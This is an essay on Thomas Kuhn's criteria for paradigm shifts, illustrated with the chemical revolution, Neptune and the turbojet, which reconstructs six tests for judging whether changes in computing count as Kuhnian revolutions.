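# Kuhn's criteria for a paradigm shift, and whether changes in computing meet them

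## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm and a revolution

A paradigm shift happens when a scientific community replaces the framework it works in with an incompatible one. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American who earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard and then moved into the history and philosophy of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that researchers in a mature science spend most of their time on routine work that takes a shared framework for granted, and that occasionally the framework breaks down and they replace it. The phrase soon spread, and people in computing have applied it to the personal computer, the internet, the web, object-oriented programming and language models. They often mean little more than a big change, which is much less specific than what Kuhn meant.

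According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, Kuhn's idea of a paradigm grew out of the year he spent among social scientists at a research centre in Stanford, California, in 1958–59. He noticed that they could not agree on the basic problems and practices of their own fields. Physicists and chemists seldom had such disagreements, though Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers. He decided that they did have a stock of achievements that everyone in the field accepted as models of good work, and he called these achievements paradigms.

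### Normal science and the exemplar

Kuhn called the period before a field has its first paradigm the pre-paradigm stage. A field at this stage can contain good scientists, but they belong to rival schools. Before Newton, some writers on light held that it was particles coming off bodies, others that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the eye sent something out. Each writer had to build the subject up from its foundations, and addressed much of the resulting book to the other schools. The stage ends when one school produces something impressive enough to attract most of the next generation. Benjamin Franklin did this for the study of electricity by explaining the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. His theory succeeded because it did better than its competitors, even though it still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively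 charged bodies.

Kuhn defines a paradigm as an achievement novel enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from other ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. He calls this remaining work normal science. For example, many scientists after Newton worked to develop the theory in his *Principia*, not to overturn it. The *Principia* implied that a single gravitational constant holds throughout the universe, but Newton did not need its value. Henry Cavendish measured it in the 1790s, and physicists refined the figure for another century. Others built apparatus to bring Newton's laws and observation closer together, and mathematicians from Euler to Hertz rewrote the mechanics in forms that were easier to apply.

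Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles. He meant problems that have a solution, with rules that limit what counts as one. Finding a cure for cancer matters far more than building a better spectrometer, but it may not be a puzzle in this sense, because nobody can be sure in advance that a cure exists. Since researchers take a puzzle's solution for granted, failure to find it reflects on the researcher and not on the theory.

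Scientists learn how to solve such puzzles mostly from worked examples, which Kuhn later called exemplars. The philosopher Wray, in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, gives the example of Johannes Kepler's model of Mars, in which the planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Astronomers then applied the model to other planets, moons and comets, which took some ingenuity each time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of tackling them, and is the standard by which the community judges a proposed solution. An astronomer who knows the Mars model knows that Jupiter's orbit is worth working out, has a method to try, and can tell a good answer from a poor one. Scientists judge a solution by its similarity to the exemplar, and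 Kuhn did not think anyone could reduce that similarity to rules.

### Anomaly, crisis and revolution

An anomaly is a result that the paradigm should account for but doesn't. Every paradigm has some, and scientists mostly live with them. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. Kuhn's view of anomalies differed from that of Karl Popper, who held that a single reproducible counterexample should be enough to refute a theory.

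Some anomalies do become serious, but Kuhn had no general rule for which ones. An anomaly may call a basic principle of the paradigm into question, or it may block something people badly want, as the errors of Ptolemy's astronomy blocked calendar reform. Ordinary research may also turn an old nuisance into a pressing problem. When the field's leading people keep failing to resolve the anomaly, they begin to lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with it. Kuhn called this loss of confidence a crisis. In the months before Werner Heisenberg's paper on matrix mechanics, for example, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he had been a movie comedian. The usual sign of a crisis is that many competing versions of the same theory appear.

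A crisis doesn't always lead to a revolution. Normal science may solve the problem, researchers may label it and leave it for a later generation with better tools, or a rival paradigm may appear and compete with the old one. Kuhn insisted that scientists never drop a paradigm until they have another to adopt, since rejecting one without a substitute would mean giving up the science. He defined a revolution as a non-cumulative episode in which a new paradigm replaces all or part of the old one, whereas an ordinary discovery adds to it. After a revolution, the community returns to normal science with different puzzles.

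### From phlogiston to oxygen

Kuhn used the chemistry of the late eighteenth century throughout the book, and it shows every one of these elements.

By 1770 chemists shared a theory of burning that came from Georg Stahl. The theory held that things burn because they contain an inflammable principle, phlogiston, which burning releases. On this account, according to the SHiPS Resource Center, an educational site, heating a metal drives off its phlogiston and leaves a powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, turns it back into metal. The theory also explained why metals resemble one another far more than their ores do (they all contain phlogiston), why burning sulphur or carbon yields acids, and why the air in a closed vessel shrinks when something burns in it.

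The normal science of the period included the study of "airs". Joseph Black showed in 1756 that fixed air, now called carbon dioxide, was consistently different from common air, and Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele later separated many more gases. All four believed in phlogiston theory and often used it to design and interpret their experiments.

Two anomalies grew out of this work. The gases and their properties became so varied that chemists could no longer apply the theory consistently. Many substances also gained weight when roasted, although according to the theory they were losing something. A few Islamic chemists had already known that some metals gained weight this way, but it had troubled hardly anyone, because chemists did not always treat weight as the measure of how much matter a thing contained. They gradually came to do so because of Newton's theory of gravitation.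 Meanwhile, they were using the balance more and had learned to keep the gases that reactions gave off, so they found more and more cases of weight gain.

They responded by suggesting that phlogiston might have negative weight, or that particles of fire might enter the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, the theory was in crisis, with almost as many versions of it as there were chemists working on gases.

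Antoine Lavoisier was already dissatisfied with the phlogiston theory in 1772, when he left a sealed note with the French Academy recording that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. Two years later Priestley heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas it gave off. According to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared in the gas and mice stayed conscious longer than in common air. Priestley first took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less phlogiston than usual, which could therefore absorb more phlogiston from a flame, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier at that point also thought it was ordinary air, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, and that burning meant combining with it.

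A routine test had misled both men. To measure the "goodness" of an air, chemists mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Common air left about one volume, and so did the new gas. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide almost nothing remained. Kuhn argued that anyone who trusted the standard procedure had unknowingly ruled out the existence of a gas that behaved like oxygen.

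The new theory reversed which substances counted as simple. Priestley thought a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston, while Lavoisier thought the calx was a compound of the metal and oxygen. The gain in weight when a metal became a calx had been a problem for the old theory, but the new one predicted it. By Kuhn's account, few of Lavoisier's contemporaries resisted the new theory for more than a decade. Priestley resisted it all his life, and he had reasons. The burning of hydrogen supported phlogiston until chemists discovered what water is made of, and the oxygen theory could not explain how one gets a combustible gas from carbon. In time a new normal science developed. Nineteenth-century chemists, working with the law of fixed proportions, had atomic weights to determine and a standard for deciding which analyses to accept.

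They also gave up an explanation. Phlogiston had explained why metals are so alike, and Lavoisier's chemistry did not. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Philosophers now call this kind of sacrifice Kuhn-loss, and it need not be permanent. Twentieth-century chemists took up the question again, and *Lost in Innovation*, an essay on the phlogiston case, notes that free electrons account for the properties that metals share.

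Historians have disputed parts of this story. *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* dates the general sense of crisis among French chemists to after 1785, when Lavoisier openly attacked phlogiston as imaginary. This is about a decade later than Kuhn placed it. If that is right, the rival theory did much to cause the crisis it is supposed to have resolved. Kuhn partly allowed for this. He noted that a new paradigm often begins to emerge before a crisis has gone far, and gave Lavoisier's sealed note as his example. Klein (2014) makes a more fundamental objection, denying that the late phlogiston systems and Lavoisier's belonged to separate theoretical traditions. Klein points to views about chemical substances, and ways of explaining their changes, that chemists had established decades before the 1770s. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* argues that no theory of scientific method has explained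 the event as philosophers usually tell it. Kuhn's favourite case therefore illustrates what he meant, but is weaker as proof that sciences develop in this way.

### One word, many senses

James Conant, who as president of Harvard had brought Kuhn into the history of science, was worried about the word "paradigm" even before the book came out. In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi quotes a letter of June 1961 in which Conant said he feared that readers would dismiss Kuhn as a man who had used the word as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything".

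Margaret Masterman, a British philosopher and linguist sympathetic to Kuhn, made the most famous complaint about his use of "paradigm". In the paper she published from a 1965 London colloquium largely about his work, she counted twenty-one senses of the word in his book and sorted them into three groups. In some passages it meant a whole way of seeing the world, in others an achievement that a community recognises and organises itself around, and in others a concrete thing to work with, such as a textbook, an instrument or a solved problem.

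Kuhn accepted much of this, and in a postscript to the second edition of 1970 he distinguished two senses of "paradigm", the disciplinary matrix and the exemplar. The disciplinary matrix is everything that the members of a scientific community share, including beliefs about what the world contains, values, exemplars, and what he called symbolic generalizations, which are formulas such as *f = ma*. Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* explains that these formulas work partly as laws and partly as definitions. Although the exemplar is one component of the matrix, Kuhn thought it was the philosophically deeper sense and the source of most of the misunderstanding.

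A community can adopt a striking new example and copy it everywhere while leaving the rest of its matrix unchanged. Calling such an example a paradigm is correct in the narrow sense, but doesn't by itself give a reason to speak of a shift. A shift doesn't have to involve a large community. The communities Kuhn describes in the postscript range from all natural scientists down to small specialities, and in 1962 he had already counted the discovery of X-rays as a change of paradigm for one segment of physics, because it forced people to redo work they had thought finished.

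### Incommensurability

Kuhn took the term "incommensurability" from geometry. No unit of length, however small, goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but one can still say which is longer. Likewise, two paradigms may lack a common measure and still be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things Kuhn meant by the term.

One is a difference in standards. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought his theory of gravity was poor because it gave no mechanism by which one body could pull another across empty space. Once physicists had accepted the theory, they stopped demanding a mechanism, and they counted it in favour of Charles Coulomb's law of electrical attraction that it resembled Newton's law. Each side in such a dispute can show that its theory does well by its own standards.

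Kuhn argued that a revolution also changes what scientists perceive. An Aristotelian who watched a stone swinging on a chain saw a body falling with difficulty, and would have asked about its weight, the height it had been raised to and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw a pendulum, and measured weight, radius, angle and time per swing. Only Galileo's measurements could have led to his laws. This is the most contested part of Kuhn's case, and some of his examples are strained. Lavoisier and Priestley, for example, differed little in what they literally saw.

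The last concerns concepts. Physicists commonly say that Newton's mechanics is a special case of Einstein's, because equations of Newton's form follow from Einstein's when speeds are far below that of light, so that (*v/c*)² is much smaller than 1. Kuhn replied that the symbols in the derived equations still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy, so the derived equations only look like Newton's laws. Whether the reply works depends on how closely the meaning of a word like "mass" is tied to the theory around it, and Kuhn thought the tie was very close. A physicist who disagrees can go on treating Newton's mechanics as a good approximation.

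In later work Kuhn built mainly on this third idea, and described revolutions as changes in how a field sorts things into kinds. Wray's example is the word "planet". For Ptolemy a planet was a star that wandered against the fixed stars, which included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. For Copernicus it was a body that circles the Sun, so the Earth became a planet and the Sun and Moon no longer were. Kuhn held that two kinds in one scheme may share members only if one of them contains the other. Both categories of planet include Mars, but neither contains the other, so an astronomer cannot simply keep both.

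### The charge of irrationality

If standards change along with theories, there may seem to be no way left to choose between the theories. Kuhn's own language encouraged this view. He compared scientific revolutions to political ones, called the change of allegiance a conversion, and said that those who adopt a new paradigm early must do so on faith. In a 1964 review, Dudley Shapere stressed the relativism in Kuhn's account. Many philosophers concluded that Kuhn had made science irrational, because they thought rationality consisted of following rules.

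Kuhn rejected the charge. In a 1977 essay he listed five values that scientists share across paradigms: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. These values guide the choice between theories but don't settle it, because two competent people may disagree about which theory is simpler, or about how much simplicity should count against accuracy. A replacement also needs puzzle-solving power. It has to solve most of the problems that brought on the crisis and keep nearly all of the old theory's ability to solve quantitative problems. It may lose some qualitative explanations, as oxygen chemistry lost phlogiston theory's explanation of why metals are alike.

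This seems a fair answer to the cruder version of the charge. People recognise a family likeness between two faces without following rules, and we don't call that irrational. Kuhn's examples of persuasion also look like argument. Astronomers went over to Copernicus, for example, in large part because Kepler's tables were more accurate than any computed from Ptolemy's theory. But the answer does not restore the idea that later theories come closer to the truth. Kuhn believed that science progresses by solving more puzzles, and more exact ones, but he denied that this gives any reason to think it is approaching a final description of nature.

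### Where the account applies

Kuhn wrote about the mature natural sciences, which Wray lists as physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology. Wray notes that Kuhn did not find the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. Kuhn left open whether any part of social science had yet acquired a paradigm.

Kuhn distinguished technology from science more firmly. He observed that in the sciences, specialist journals, learned societies and a place in the curriculum have usually arrived with a field's first paradigm. He excepted medicine, law and technology because they exist mainly to meet an outside need, so in those fields these institutions don't show that a paradigm exists. This difference is central to normal science, in which scientists work for an audience of colleagues and can pick problems that look soluble. Engineers often have to take on a problem because somebody urgently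 needs it solved, whether or not the tools exist.

Kuhn described communities whose members share exemplars, use them to choose puzzles, and judge one another's solutions. Computing is partly mathematical, and Kuhn counted mathematics among the fields whose first paradigms date from prehistory. But much of computing is engineering, and customers rather than colleagues decide which products survive. Anyone applying Kuhn's ideas to computing, whether through six tests drawn from his account or through a later idea such as the "technological paradigm", therefore first has to show that some group in computing resembles the communities he described.

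## Six tests for a claimed paradigm shift

Kuhn argued from historical cases, qualified many of his generalisations with "usually" or "often", and left no checklist for recognising a revolution. The six tests below are therefore a reconstruction. Each turns a recurring feature of his account into a question that someone could answer from the historical record.

| Test | Question to ask | A claim fails if | Weight |
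|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consensus | Which group shared a framework beforehand, and what did it contain? | there was no such group, or only rival schools | Required |
| Trouble | Had the group begun to doubt that its framework could cope? | members were solving their problems and had no serious complaint | Usual |
| Replacement | Did members have to give up part of the old framework to adopt the new one? | they could keep all they had and add the new thing to it | Required |
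| Changed standards | Do members choose different problems or judge solutions differently, and what did they lose? | the new way only scored higher on the old measures | Required |
| Changed concepts | Did central terms change their meaning, so that the two sides misunderstood each other? | a glossary of new words would have cleared up every misunderstanding | Required |
| New normal work | Do newcomers learn from different solved problems, and find new puzzles in them? | teaching and research look the same many years later | Confirms later |

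### The evidence for each test

Testing for prior consensus begins with finding the group that might have shared it, because, as Kuhn wrote in his 1970 postscript, a paradigm primarily governs a group of practitioners, not a subject matter. A whole discipline is easy to identify from its members' degrees, the societies they joined and the journals they read. Identifying a speciality requires finding out who went to the same small conferences, exchanged drafts and cited one another. Kuhn expected this to turn up communities of perhaps a hundred people, and sometimes far fewer.

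The members need not agree about everything, only about what their daily work depends on. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists shared the use of constant proportions and combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. A good sign of sufficient agreement is that research papers don't defend the field's foundations. A field that reaches its first consensus has not replaced one shared framework with another. This distinction is not sharp, however, because by 1970 Kuhn had decided that the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms too. A claim about one such school can therefore pass the test, as long as nobody presents the school as the whole field.

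Kuhn lists the symptoms of a field in trouble: competing versions of the theory, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, and a turn to philosophy and to arguments about fundamentals. A historian can look for these whether or not a revolution followed, which keeps the test from being circular. Scientists rarely admit to a crisis explicitly, though Einstein recalled that it was "as if the ground had been pulled out from under one". The best evidence dates from before the new framework won, since its supporters later have reason to describe the earlier period as hopeless. Kuhn also used the absence of crisis to explain why some good ideas are not adopted when first proposed. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC, but astronomers had no reason to accept this because Earth-centred astronomy had no difficulty that his proposal could relieve.

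Whether a novelty replaces anything depends on what people already believe. In 1962 Kuhn gave the example of life on the moon. Finding it would have overturned part of what scientists thought they knew about the moon, whereas finding life in some obscure part of the galaxy would not have contradicted existing beliefs. The test is therefore whether the new and old beliefs conflict, for example by leading to predictions that cannot both be right. Such a conflict can be hard to see afterwards. The law of energy conservation now seems only to connect several older theories, but physicists could accept it only after they had given up the caloric theory, which treated heat as a substance.

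People may keep using an old theory as a tool long after a revolution, even though researchers no longer rely on it to decide what to investigate next. Engineers still calculate with Newton's mechanics, and Kuhn remarked that one can justify teaching Earth-centred astronomy to surveyors. He still counted the changes brought by Einstein and Copernicus as revolutions.

A change in standards is easiest to see when people stop requiring something they once required. Nineteenth-century physicists were sure that light waves needed a material ether to travel through, and some of the ablest worked on the standard problem of designing a mechanical model of it. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gave no account of the ether and made it harder to give one. According to Kuhn, many physicists at first rejected the theory for that reason. But they found the theory hard to do without, and in the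 early twentieth century they stopped trying to design an ether. They no longer thought it unscientific to speak of an electrical "displacement" without specifying what had moved.

For a recent episode, one would look at what examiners, referees and prize committees reward and what they no longer penalise. What the new approach gives up matters because it helps to distinguish a change of standards from plain improvement. If the new approach does better on the old measure and gives up nothing, supporters of both approaches can agree on which is better. Doing better on the old measure does not count against a claimed paradigm shift, however, since Kuhn thought a striking gain in quantitative precision was among the most persuasive arguments for a new paradigm.

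Kuhn's postscript illustrates changed concepts by comparing two laws. The Joule–Lenz law states that the heat a current produces is proportional to the resistance and to the square of the current. Physicists already knew what "heat", "current" and "resistance" meant, so the law told them something new about the three. Ohm's law, that current equals voltage divided by resistance, could not be true while "current" and "resistance" kept their old meanings. Kuhn says this is why it met strenuous opposition and the Joule–Lenz law did not. He had come to suspect that every revolution involves giving up some statement that people had treated as partly true by definition. To test for changed concepts, one can look for a sentence that sounded absurd to one side and sensible to the other. For example, some people called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved. They were not simply mistaken,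 because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth".

The two sides must misunderstand each other only partially. Doppelt (2006), in *Scientific Revolutions*, recounts that early critics, including Shapere and Israel Scheffler, took Kuhn to mean that rival paradigms share no language. They objected that such rivals would have nothing to disagree about, and that a revolution in physics would be no different from physicists leaving to become neuroscientists. A claimed paradigm shift passes this test when the two sides share enough language to argue but mean different things by some important words.

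New normal work takes the longest to appear. When John Dalton proposed that atoms combine only in simple whole-number ratios, chemists took from him, in Kuhn's words, "a new way of practicing chemistry". They rewrote old percentages as ratios by weight and looked for more such ratios. Some earlier measurements did not fit. Joseph Proust, a skilled experimenter, had found a ratio of 1.47 to 1 for the oxygen in the two oxides of copper, where Dalton's theory required 2 to 1. Chemists needed almost another generation to bring such figures into line. Evidence for this test can be found in textbooks, exercises and students' first research problems. Kuhn also suggested that a shift in the literature cited by research papers might indicate a revolution, an idea close to later citation measures.

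### Which tests a claim must pass

A claim has to pass the tests of consensus, replacement, standards and concepts. Replacement is part of Kuhn's definition of a revolution, and without an earlier consensus there is nothing shared to replace. The tests of standards and concepts rest on his explanation of how revolutions differ from ordinary research. He held that the usual procedures for judging a solution cannot settle a choice between paradigms, because the two sides disagree about those procedures and partly misunderstand each other. If both sides accept the same problems and measures and mean the same things by their words, they can compare the proposals as two answers to one puzzle and choose the better one without changing framework.

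This makes the reconstruction stricter than Kuhn sometimes was. He wrote that standards "usually" shift, and he was willing to count the discovery of X-rays, which arguably changed the meaning of few of the terms physicists used. Doppelt also defends a respectable reading of Kuhn based almost entirely on standards, which he presents as the more moderate version of incommensurability. On this reading, the two sides may share much of their language and data and offer each other good reasons, but still weigh those reasons differently because each has its own view of what the science is for. An episode that changed standards but not concepts could therefore still be a revolution. It seems best to treat such an episode as borderline, and to say an episode clearly fails only if neither standards nor concepts changed.

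Kuhn explicitly withdrew trouble as a requirement. In 1962 he had assumed that crises were a necessary precondition for new theories, but in the postscript he called crisis only the "usual prelude" to a revolution and said that nothing important in his argument depended on its being more. He added that a crisis need not come from the work of the community that experiences it. A new instrument such as the electron microscope, or new laws such as Maxwell's, may develop in one speciality and cause a crisis when another has to absorb them. So a change in programming would not fail this test just because programmers' methods had been working well until new hardware arrived.

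Nobody can apply the last test, whether new normal work has appeared, while a framework is young. At that stage it has few textbooks and few solved problems, and its supporters are working partly on trust. But if normal work is still missing after a generation, the supposed revolution probably did not happen.

Size is not among the tests. Kuhn complained in the postscript that some readers thought he was concerned only with upheavals on the scale of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin or Einstein. He replied that a revolution need not be large or seem revolutionary to outsiders, and that the community undergoing it may consist of "fewer than twenty-five people". Astronomers, for example, could treat X-rays as one more addition to knowledge because their own paradigms were unaffected.

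For the same reason, social impact is not one of the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes that Kuhn had kept it as a criterion in his earlier book on Copernicus, but that his later work increasingly treated revolutions as changes inside specialist communities, which insulate themselves from the wider society. An invention that changes how billions of people live is therefore not necessarily a paradigm shift, which may interest almost nobody outside a single specialty.

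### A case that should fail: Neptune

The discovery of Neptune is useful for checking the tests because it was famous and startling, yet it was ordinary research under Newton's paradigm. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and over the following decades the planet strayed from the path astronomers had computed. Some wondered whether Newton's law of gravity failed so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed instead that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and they calculated from the discrepancies where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

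There was clearly a prior consensus, since mathematical astronomers had shared Newton's mechanics for about a century. There was also an anomaly, though hardly a crisis. The claim fails the other three requirements. Astronomers added a planet and kept Newton's law. They still judged such work by how well computed positions matched observed ones, and they still meant the same things by "planet" and "gravity". The result of the last test is less clear. The discovery of Neptune provided a celebrated new exemplar, the inference of an unseen body from the disturbance it causes, and astronomers copied it. New exemplars can therefore appear within an old framework, which is one reason not to let this test decide a case alone.

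Le Verrier tried the method again in 1859, when he reported that the point in Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was moving slightly faster than theory allowed. He proposed that unseen matter inside the orbit was the cause. Observers searched there for a planet, which they called Vulcan, but never found one. Kuhn points out that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury, and that the discrepancy vanished with general relativity "after a crisis that it had had no role in creating". It is hard to see how anyone in 1860 could have told from the anomalies alone that this one would need a new theory, when the similar earlier one had led to a new planet.

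### Whether any revolution is strictly Kuhnian

It is also uncertain whether the pattern behind the tests has ever occurred in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars dispute whether there have been any revolutions in Kuhn's strict sense, and what such a revolution would be. Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield wrote in 1961, the year before Kuhn's book, that thoroughgoing revolutions in science were "just about out of the question". In 1996 Steven Shapin opened a book on the Scientific Revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries by denying that there had been any such thing. In a 2005 history of science textbook, Peter Bowler and Iwan Morus asked of nearly every major development whether it was a genuine revolution, at least by Kuhn's standards.

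Much of the doubt concerns continuity. Historians who look closely at the supposed revolutionaries find that they relied heavily on their predecessors and kept part of the old tradition. This is a serious objection to the idea that everything changes at once, but a weaker one to the six tests, which allow a framework to change partially and over a long time. Still, an episode that passes the tests should be read as fitting Kuhn's pattern only about as well as his own best cases do, and historians' disputes over Lavoisier show that those fit imperfectly. It would be unfair to hold changes in computing to a stricter standard than the revolution in chemistry.

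### Turning theories of change into testable claims

By the 1980s, philosophers had offered several general theories of how science changes, supported mostly by hand-picked examples. To make these theories testable, the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan and seven colleagues broke them into short theses in *Scientific Change* (1986), citing the pages each came from. They used the neutral phrase "guiding assumptions" for what Kuhn called a paradigm and other philosophers called a research programme or research tradition. Their list of theses has thirty-nine numbered headings, many with several separate claims beneath them.

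Set side by side, the theories contradict one another. According to the theses that Laudan and colleagues drew from Kuhn, a new set of assumptions seldom explains everything the old one explained successfully. According to those they drew from Popper and Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who tried to combine Popper's insights with Kuhn's, it always does. They also present Kuhn as holding that guiding assumptions change abruptly and totally, and Laudan and Toulmin as disagreeing. The theories agree on a few points. Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan and Paul Feyerabend all held that scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions until they have an alternative, which gives some support for making replacement central.

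Condensing Kuhn's claims into theses dropped a qualification in at least one case. One thesis is that a revolution wholly displaces the old assumptions, but on one of the pages cited for it, Kuhn defined a revolution as replacing a paradigm "in whole or in part". A historian who found a partial replacement would refute the thesis but not Kuhn's definition. A single good counterexample can refute a thesis that contains "never" or "always", but testing a thesis that contains "seldom" requires counting cases, and the count will depend on which cases one picks.

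In the companion collection, *Scrutinizing Science*, historians asked such questions about particular episodes. The chapters on the chemical revolution and on molecular geometry in nineteenth-century France deal with shifts in guiding assumptions. Others, on Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether and on theories of fermentation, examine what scientists do when their assumptions run into empirical difficulties. A chapter on polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist, examines how scientists appraise a theory. Asking specific questions works better than asking whether an episode "was Kuhnian", because a historian can find that one of Kuhn's claims holds for it and another does not. The six tests take the same approach on a smaller scale. Kuhn's model has not fully survived such scrutiny, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that virtually no one who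 studies science now accepts it as correct in detail.

### Cohen's alternative: ask the witnesses

I. Bernard Cohen, a historian of science at Harvard, relied instead on testimony in *Revolution in Science* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his four conditions, all of which an episode must meet. The scientists involved must see themselves as revolutionaries, and relevant contemporaries must agree that a revolution is under way. Documentary histories must count the episode as a revolution. Later historians and philosophers must agree, and so must later scientists in the field.

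These conditions are useful because one can check them without settling what a paradigm is, and because they exclude people who announced revolutions that nobody noticed and people whose admirers called them revolutionaries only after their deaths. But they give some odd results. Copernicus was conservative and few people paid attention to his work for half a century, so by Cohen's conditions his achievement was not a revolution. Max Planck's radiation law of 1900 became central to quantum theory, yet Kuhn, in a later historical study, found it surprisingly hard to show that Planck was a revolutionary at the time or thought of himself as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly ordinary work may open up a new field without anyone having intended a revolt.

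Kuhn also gave a reason to be cautious about later scientists' accounts. He argued that textbooks hide revolutions by including only those parts of earlier work that contribute to present problems, so that the science seems to have grown brick by brick. Scientists do the same with their own pasts. Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory, all of which suggest he was interested early on in the problem he became famous for solving. If Kuhn is right, later practitioners may sincerely deny that a real revolution took place.

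In computing, the bias may well be the opposite. "Revolution" and "paradigm shift" are words of praise, and participants, journalists and historians may use them freely, so an episode could satisfy Cohen's conditions just because people habitually talk this way. Testimony is still valuable evidence for the six tests, especially when it is dated and specific. For example, a letter complaining that the new people have misunderstood what a program is would be better evidence of changed concepts than any number of later tributes.

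### Common errors

People stretch the definition most easily by changing the community partway through an argument. They find the prior consensus among engineers, the trouble among customers, the replacement in the market and the changed concepts among university researchers. Each finding may be true, but no single group has gone through a revolution. People also stretch the definition by shrinking the community until the claim holds. Even Kuhn's communities of twenty-five people were specialities with their own problems and standards. A small team that adopts a new tool has in some sense changed how it works, but if it keeps the same problems and standards, it has not replaced its framework.

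Hindsight can hide a revolution, as Kuhn said textbooks do, or add a crisis that nobody felt at the time. It can also lead people to credit earlier thinkers with a concept they did not have. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a falling body travel a distance proportional to the square of the time. Kuhn objected that Galileo had said no such thing and seldom mentioned forces when discussing falling bodies, so Newton had credited him with answering a question he could not have asked. Saying that an early computer designer "really" invented a later idea is the same mistake. The remedy is to use documents from the time and to read their terms as the people who wrote them did.

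Speed is a poor test of a paradigm shift because some of the best candidates for revolutions were slow. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death, and by Kuhn's account more than half a century passed before scientists generally accepted Newton's work, particularly on the Continent. Kuhn had encouraged people to expect speed by comparing a revolution to the sudden switch in how a person sees an ambiguous drawing, but he later admitted that he had confused what happens to an individual with what happens to a community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wray concludes that a revolution need not be abrupt and should be judged by how thoroughly the community changes.

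Sales figures can show that one product has replaced another, but they can't show on their own that a paradigm has changed. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that capitalism works by revolutionising its own structure, "incessantly destroying the old one, incessantly creating a new one", and a product that drives another off the market is a good example. But buyers may switch because the new product is cheaper or does the old job better, in which case they are judging it by the standards they already had. The firm that made the old product may be ruined while its engineers join the competitor and keep solving much the same problems in much the same way.

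## Deciding what is being judged: a machine, an industry, a profession or a science

A new technology usually affects several groups, and they don't all lose the same things. At the end of the Second World War, the US government's aircraft-engine laboratory in Cleveland switched from piston engines to jets and rockets almost overnight. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a NASA history of early jet research, describes how an engineer there, John Sloop, went home one evening partway through writing a report on fouled spark plugs. By morning his desk was in another building and he was officially working on how to cool rocket engines. Aerodynamicists at the sister laboratory at Langley, in Virginia, also took up jets, but they kept studying how air flows over solid shapes, now at higher speeds. Airline passengers eventually got faster journeys.

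Whether the jet was a paradigm shift depends on which community is being judged. Judging such a claim requires naming a community and the years in question, then finding out what its members shared before the change: which solved problems they copied, how they ranked solutions, and what they meant by their main terms. The six tests are worth applying to that group only after this has been done.

A machine cannot have a revolution in Kuhn's sense, because it has no beliefs or standards to change, so a claim about a revolution in machines has to be restated as one about the people who design, build or use them. The firms in an industry sell to the same customers, but their employees may have different training, and a firm can enter or leave the industry without anyone changing their mind. A profession is a better candidate. Designers of aircraft engines, for example, learn from the same successful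 engines, recognise the same problems and can criticise one another's solutions, even though an outside customer often sets the problem. A research science fits best, because Kuhn was describing research sciences.

### Constant and the turbojet

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant made one of the most careful attempts to find something like Kuhn's pattern in engineering. He studied communities of practitioners, groups of engineers who share a tradition of designing a certain kind of thing. In aircraft propulsion, the tradition was a piston engine turning a propeller. Constant took this approach because he thought the usual explanations of invention, a unique genius or a new combination of old ideas, did not fit the jet engine. He offered his account as a simplified model to guide historical research, not as a finished theory.

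In the early 1930s propellers gave American airlines the reliable flight at 100 to 200 miles per hour that they wanted. Kuhn's anomalies were mostly failures that had already happened, so Constant introduced the idea of a presumptive anomaly. Engineers face one when science indicates that a technology that still works will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better.

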